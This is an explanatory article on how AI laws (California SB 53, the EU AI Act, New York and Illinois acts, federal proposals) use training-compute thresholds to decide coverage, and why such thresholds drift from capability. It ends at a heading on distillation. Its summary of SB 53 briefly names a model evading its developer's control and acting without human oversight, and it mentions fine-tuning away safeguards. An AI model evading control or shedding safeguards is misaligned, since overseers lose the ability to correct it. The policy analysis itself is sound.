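# AI regulation when capabilities are hard to measure: how thresholds and categories go wrong

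## How an AI law decides which models it covers

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence apply only to some AI models, so each law needs a coverage rule that determines which models or companies are subject to its duties. Legislators would like to cover models based on what they can do, such as helping a novice build a weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Nobody can yet measure these capabilities reliably, so most legislators have relied on something easier to count, usually the amount of computation used to make the model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules of this kind, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal ones.

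Suppose two companies release models that do equally well on every test, including tests of help with biological weapons. Company A trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Company B used a more efficient method and needed only 4 × 10^25, a third as many. California's threshold is 10^26, so Company A must publish a report on its model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but Company B doesn't have to do either. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so both models are regulated there.

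The companies are invented, but Michelle Lopes Maldonado raises the same concern in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, which warns that models with identical capabilities may face different rules. The article names no actual pair. Documenting one would require a public compute figure for each model and general agreement that their abilities are equal, and both are scarce.

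### Basic terms

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

FLOP is a total number of operations, not a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. Even specialists get this wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, expands the abbreviation as operations "per second".

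A foundation model is a general-purpose model like those behind today's chatbots. The US state laws define it as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only analyzes chest X-rays would not qualify, however much compute its developer used.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run some evaluations to find out whether a model gives meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks, or can act beyond human control. They then compare the results with the limits in their own safety policies.

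### The parts of a coverage rule

A coverage rule has six parts: the harm legislators want to prevent, a proxy for that harm, a cutoff, the evidence that a model has crossed the cutoff, the duty that follows, and a way to revise the rule. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has all six. The AGORA archive of AI laws includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The harm in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

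- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The harm is hard to measure because it lies in the future. Whether a model could give expert-level help to someone building a weapon has to be judged from tests and expert opinion, since the law exists to prevent the casualties that would confirm it. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also partly circular, because it counts only harm from a "frontier model", which the statute defines by compute. If a model below the compute threshold helped to kill 60 people, the deaths would not fall under the definition, and SB 53 would encourage but not require the developer to report the incident.

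Legislators favor training compute as a proxy for dangerous ability because it is easy to count and hard to fake, as Rijo explains in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The proxy works to the extent that the models trained with the most compute are also the ones that could do the most damage. Checking this would require a good measure of dangerous ability to compare with the compute figures, and that measure is missing. The proxy can therefore stop tracking dangerous ability some time before anyone can prove it. Maldonado gives reasons to expect this: developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, they derive small models from large ones, and newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing after training, when they answer a question.

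SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting the original training run and any later training by the developer. Legislators without a good measure of capability have to pick a round number like this, because they can't look for the level of compute at which dangerous abilities start to appear and draw the line there. The Center for Data Innovation article finds no strong technical basis for 10^26. The Biden administration first used the number in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and the states then adopted it.

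The round number a law picks as its threshold greatly affects how many models it covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European threshold of 10^25 covers about eighteen models and the Californian threshold of 10^26 covers three.

Such counts are uncertain because outsiders mostly have to estimate how much compute developers have used. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 in June 2025, nearly twice the CSIS figure for a date eleven months later. The two counts probably cover different sets of models. The gaps above 10^26 are more informative. CSIS concludes that the revenue and compute tests would in practice reach only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. Yet the same report describes White House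 concern over Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Mythos is most likely missing from the CSIS list because there is no public estimate of its compute, so its absence is poor evidence that its training run was small.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but so far outsiders have had difficulty verifying whether a model meets it. A capability threshold would probably do worse on all three, because a developer must train and test a model to learn what it can do, and outsiders need access to the model to repeat the tests.

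SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. CSIS describes the law as covering only companies above the revenue threshold, but the text in AGORA applies the first two duties to frontier developers of any size.

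The compute trigger avoids the problem of measuring capabilities, but the problem returns when a large developer has to comply, because its framework must describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If its tests miss an ability, the company will see nothing to mitigate and may still comply fully with the law. How serious a mistake in coverage is also depends on the duties the law imposes. A developer wrongly placed in California's lighter tier has to publish a web page and keep a reporting procedure, while under a licensing law the same mistake could delay a release.

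Revision in California starts with that yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can enact them. The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In either system, the people revising a threshold need evidence that it is in the wrong place. But only developers above the threshold have to file reports, so regulators hear least about the dangerous models that the law has missed.

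### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Over-inclusion means covering models that pose little of the targeted risk. Under-inclusion means missing models that do pose it.

Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", because developers whose models come nowhere near causing a catastrophe have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. It also extends a regime meant for exceptional models to ordinary ones. Under-inclusion leaves a risky system outside the one regime meant for it, and can reassure people who ought to be worried. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that looked to a model's size and cost. He wrote, in the passage that CSIS quotes, that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". In the findings of SB 53, the legislature similarly accepted that models from smaller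 companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

A rule can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones at the same time. Lowering the cutoff brings in more models of both kinds, and raising it brings in fewer. Only a proxy that tracks danger more closely reduces both errors. New York's original law applied only to models whose compute cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2026, legislators removed both provisions in a single amendment, which widened the law's reach by dropping the cost floor and narrowed it by dropping distilled models.

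Lawmakers who use a revenue threshold deliberately accept that the stricter rules won't cover some dangerous models. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is. A firm with $400 million in revenue could own the most capable model in the world and still have only California's lighter duties.

The fifteen or so models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations show how hard it is to tell whether a law covers too many models or too few. California's law leaves them out, while the EU's presumes that they pose systemic risk. The laws differ partly because the EU's aims at a wider set of harms. Beyond that, which approach is right depends on what the models can do, and that can't be determined from their compute. The EU law allows for corrections in both directions. A developer can rebut the presumption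 by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European AI Office can designate a model below the threshold. Both corrections require evidence about capability, so they are only as reliable as the tests that produce it.

### The main triggers in December 2026

The EU and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws that define which AI models they cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions nearly word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, making the state the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the final act, uses the same compute and revenue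 thresholds as California and requires safety frameworks and yearly audits from 2028.

The federal texts are all proposals. The Great American AI Act largely follows the state definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The act's frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers that her revision and the newer MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would create, but gives no compute or revenue figure for any of them.

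| Rule | Status | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Law | General-purpose model as capable as the most advanced ones; presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Law, signed September 2025 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework above $500 million revenue |
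| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits above $500 million revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Same 10^26 line as California | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports |
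| FRONTIER Act | House bill of July 2026, since revised | Frontier developers, in tiers by size (July version) | Independent evaluation; government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Advanced AI models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Federal safety standards; government evaluators inside companies |
| Executive Order 14110 | Issued 2023, revoked January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government |

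The newest federal proposals would impose much heavier consequences on covered models than the state laws do. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would let the government block a dangerous model, and MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models become more capable, so the agency would have to measure how much they improve. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so its definition of a frontier model would have to fit models that mostly haven't been trained yet.

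## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers seldom publish the compute figures these laws rely on, but an outsider who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute with simple arithmetic.

### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula is approximate because it omits some smaller calculations. The European Commission's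 guidelines give a similar relationship without the 6. In the passage Sayssa quotes in *Training compute* (2025), compute is "typically proportional" to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

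That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs one more step. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion are active for any one token, and only those add to the operations. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion training tokens:

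6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

So DeepSeek-V3 is under both thresholds. Someone who used the total parameter count would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk.

Both models are now old. With a newer open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), outsiders can count the parameters, but they have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. With a closed model, they often have neither figure.

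Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved. The Commission accepts either method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take roughly a year to reach 10^26 operations. Real runs are slower because chips spend some time waiting for data, so the estimate depends on a utilization figure that usually only the developer knows.

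### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

The evidence that compute tracks how good a model is comes from scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Loss measures how far off its predictions are on text it hasn't seen, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Researchers have found that loss falls along a power law:

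loss ≈ α × C^(−β)

Here C is compute, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. If β is 0.05, roughly the value in the 2020 study that popularized scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve to their losses, and forecast the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Kaplan, the 2020 study's lead author and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

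Regulators also need to predict particular dangerous abilities from loss, and nobody has found a comparable law for that. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and very few tokens concern pathogens or software exploits, so it could improve because a model got better at punctuation. Data quality also matters, but training compute doesn't measure it. Every additional piece of training data adds calculations, as JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* explains, and a page of spam adds as many as a page of virology.

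OpenAI's own figures show how loose this second step can be. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist proposed that AI developers use loss as a common yardstick and published its results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before.

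*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the developer rewards a model for good answers.

OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample from its own codebase, and a broader sample might separate models that look alike on this one. Still, the data fit AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark, quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, nobody could have derived a legal threshold from the loss curve. Compute is an even less direct measure of dangerous abilities than loss.

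### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and defend it by comparing it with what else a regulator could use at the same point. They argue that:

- compute correlates with capability, and so with risk;
- developers can calculate it cheaply;
- developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test;
- it is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model;
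- cloud companies could confirm how much a customer used without revealing trade secrets;
- it rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out developers with little money.

The third advantage already has a practical use in Europe. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may have to notify the authorities before training ends.

Some of the other advantages are less secure. Cloud companies can check developers that rent their computers, but not a developer that runs its own data centers. Compute is hard to game only for a given design and training method. California's legislators also didn't rely on compute alone to avoid burdening startups. A State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill that became SB 53, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

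Critics dispute the first advantage. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether a model's risk changes at a particular level of compute. The AI developer Cohere, which has a commercial interest in the answer, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models to look at and to get companies to spend money on understanding the risks. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators could demand some safeguards from the start as a precaution, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary. Other measures, such as capability tests, track risk more closely, but Heim and Koessler think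 they are too slow and difficult for a first pass.

This reply works better for over-inclusion than for under-inclusion. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, with some loss of time and money for the developer, but the regulator never examines a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other laws. Their argument is also weaker when a law attaches heavy duties directly to the compute figure, since a crude filter is easier to defend when it triggers only a notification and some tests.

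In the press, defenders of compute thresholds put more weight on reducing the burden of AI regulation. A month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called the thresholds the best tool for this. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that regulators should use several types of threshold for different purposes, but were divided on what role compute should play.

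### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the order as the first "living example" of a compute threshold. At the time, 10^26 was above the estimated compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models, according to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a guide to the California bill, which uses the same number. No model had reached 10^26, so nobody could have tested one and found it dangerous. The government wanted to hear early about the next generation of models, which was a reasonable basis for a reporting rule but not evidence that the danger starts at 10^26.

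The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This was a thousand times lower than the general threshold, so the drafters evidently thought the same amount of compute could be much more dangerous in one field than in another. The state laws kept only the general threshold.

The EU's negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, six weeks after the executive order, and set their threshold at 10^25, ten times lower than the American one. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold but below the American one. The Act doesn't derive 10^25 from test results or explain why the danger should begin there. Some of the research came after the Act became law, including *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study that Heim co-wrote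 and the Commission's own science service published the following year.

The Commission acknowledges in its July 2025 guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). The guidelines also contain a lower threshold, which helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10^22 for this threshold and raised it to 10^23 after a consultation.

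In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each of the two main thresholds on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent of top speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million after multiplying by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failures. The same calculation for 10^25 gives about $10 million.

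Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies than it expected. The later counts of 18 and 33 models above 10^25 are consistent with that prediction.

### What goes into the count

The formula with the 6 covers a single training run. Developers now do a lot of computing before and after that run, and lawmakers have to decide how much of it counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method for counting it. The European Commission (2025) has since added an annex on the subject to its guidelines, while California's statute covers it in one sentence.

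| Computing for | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | No express rule | Counts |
| Abandoned training runs | No express rule | Probably doesn't count |
| Changes by another company | No minimum size | Modifier becomes the provider above one-third of the original compute |

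Both laws count reinforcement learning, although Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining. They gave three reasons: scaling laws describe pretraining; fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, and at most about 14 percent; and developers fine-tune the same model so often that they would have to keep recalculating. The second reason is now weaker. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers have since shifted from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Counting only pretraining would now leave out the stage that gave these models much of their reasoning ability.

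Summing the two kinds of compute is also a problem because nobody knows how much an operation at each stage improves a model's abilities. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from MIRI, a research group that favors strict limits on AI, lists this as an open question. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1 percent more for fine-tuning. The legal total is 1.01 × 10^25, but by those estimates the model could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

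Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method wasn't critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that started from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would have passed 10^27 by 2026, and no accounting choice could have kept its model under California's threshold.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that many leading models are much closer to the threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) pieced this together in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, from Kaplan's article and posts by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A reply in the thread notes that the statement does not rule out that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.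 Anthropic had earlier said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a note posted by Willison (2025).

For models this close to California's threshold, the method of counting could determine whether the developer owes a transparency report. For example, a developer may use an existing model to generate billions of pages of synthetic training text, throw most of them away, and train on the rest. The EU counts this computing toward the total, although the developer may have no record of which operations produced the pages it kept. SB 53 counts the "original training run" and later modifications, but doesn't specify whether generating the training data is part of the run.

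The total also depends on whether abandoned runs count. The EU count covers computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, as PPC Land describes it, and an abandoned run doesn't contribute to the final model. Clark's allowance for bugs and failures indicates how much computing this could involve. If a final run took 7 × 10^25 operations and failures added another 50%, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. California's rules would then cover the model only if failed runs counted.

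The two systems differ most over models that one company builds and another modifies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU guidelines, the second company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Orrick notes that this is an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could depart from it. When a company can't find out the original figure, it can use the guidelines' fixed amounts, which are one-third of 10^23 for general-purpose models and one-third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

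One-third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's AI Office knew of no existing modification that would bring a company under the rules for systemic risk when it published its draft, and it described the threshold as "forward-looking". The rule spares thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But it also exempts a company that strips out a model's safeguards through further training, since this takes far less than a third of the original compute. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute, and neither would become the provider.

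Under SB 1047, the bill vetoed in California, a fine-tuned model would have counted as new only after another 3 × 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. SB 53 has no such minimum. It adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it therefore becomes a frontier model after the company spends another 1.1 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

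It is less clear what happens when a startup fine-tunes somebody else's model. If the original run counts toward the startup's total, an afternoon of fine-tuning on a model already above 10^26 operations could make the startup a frontier developer. If it doesn't, the startup could train the most capable open model available for almost 10^26 more operations without being covered by the law.

Neither approach fits models that developers assemble from parts. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes model merging, in which a developer combines parts of several models into one that performs better than any of them. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model's training compute might count as 1.2 × 10^26 operations, as 6 × 10^25, or as only the small amount used for the merger.

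## Why a fixed compute line drifts away from capability

Even if every law counted operations in the same way, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not correspond to the same level of capability in 2026 as in 2023. Developers get more capability out of each operation every year through better algorithms, better data and more effective post-training (the stages after pretraining). They can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or by training it on a stronger model's outputs, which takes less compute than training the stronger model did.

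### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same ability. If a method needs a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^25 operations reaches the ability that would take 4 × 10^25 with the old method. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute, but the laws count only the operations the developer performed.

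Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year. An ability that first took 10^26 operations will need 10^26 / g^t after t years, and it falls below 10^25 after

t = ln 10 / ln g

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The compute needed would fall from the American threshold to the European one in about 2.1 years if g is 3, and in about 7 months if g is 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the slower rate with an example in which training a model takes 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and training an equally good one in 2024 takes only about 1,000.

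### Why estimates of the rate differ so widely

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

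The two studies also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a benchmark score falls once some model has reached it. Other researchers study how much algorithmic improvements speed up progress in the most advanced models. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is also the more relevant rate for the calculation above, which concerns an ability that some model has already reached.

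For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then used the slope of a line through them to estimate how much the compute needed fell each year. At one score, it fell about 30,000-fold a year, based on less than seven months of data. The weighted average across all scores is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Leaving out that one score would cut the average to about 25-fold.

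A commenter objected that the result depended on two models reputed to waste compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and the same median. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher forecast 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a value between 2 and 200.

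Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates, found that their error bars run from 1.1 to 300. Its author mainly blames a shortage of data, since developers often keep their compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to track a long trend. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. An earlier study by the same author assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

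Researchers also disagree about what the measured gains consist of. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the gain comes from a few methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations they tested have small gains that don't grow with scale and add up to less than tenfold.

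If that is right, a small developer that adopts the leaders' methods won't get the same gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to a scale 100,000 times larger. The Epoch AI review suggests that much of the progress came from better training data instead. Its best guess for g is 10, counting all stages of training.

| Yearly fall (g) | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
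|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 10^23 | 2.9 years | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Best guess in the Epoch AI review | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 10 months | 2 × 10^22 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 5 × 10^20 |

The last figure is several hundred times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so a rate of 60 probably describes a short burst of catching up that could not continue for years. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from the American threshold to below the European one in under three years, which is about how long ago the 10^26 figure first appeared in an executive order.

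### Post-training

California and the EU both count a developer's post-training, including reinforcement learning, toward their compute thresholds. But two models with similar compute totals can differ greatly in ability, depending on how well their developers used post-training.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, tabulates an example from Kaplan's article for Anthropic. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. GPT-4.5 is one of the three models CSIS counted above 10^26, and o3 isn't on the list. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, but if the estimates are right, California's threshold would cover the weaker of the two.

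Nobody has measured the yearly gain from post-training well, because developers publish little about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a threefold gain in efficiency each year, on top of about threefold from pretraining. Together they would make g about 9, and the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take just over a year.

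Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing is only indirect evidence that post-training caused the speedup, but a threshold based on the earlier relationship between compute and ability would have become outdated faster once the speedup began.

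### Inference compute

Developers can also improve a trained model's performance without changing its weights. They can have it write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. They can also run it inside a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools. All of this uses inference compute, the computing a model does when it answers or acts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none of them covers inference compute.

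Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research suggested that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = pretraining + 0.7 × added inference

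Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of pretraining, so the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The lower and upper ends of the research range would give 10^26 and 10^28, but the model's legal status is the same in every case.

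Someone other than the developer can add the inference compute. Ord points out that a user could multiply it many times over for a few important tasks and use little for ordinary ones. That matters for laws about catastrophic risk, because one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Ord also notes that many techniques for improving a weak model reach a plateau, after which more inference compute doesn't help. If someone gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount, most of it might bring little benefit. Raising the plateau takes substantial research, but developers were raising it quickly. OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

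The gains also depend on the task, and are largest where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and where people need a long time to think. Finding a software flaw probably fits that description better than growing a pathogen, where checking a step takes a laboratory. The number of chips is another limit, because if each answer takes 100 times the computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which governments could monitor.

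Ord objects to counting inference compute toward the threshold because a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody used it. Ord instead suggests a law with two tiers. It could cover every model above 10^26 operations of pretraining, and also any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training enables it to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord concedes that this would be more complex and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more models, since leading developers now train most of their models to reason at length. The lower tier would include DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on the V3 model described earlier, at about 3 × 10^24 operations.

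### Distillation and other ways to derive a model

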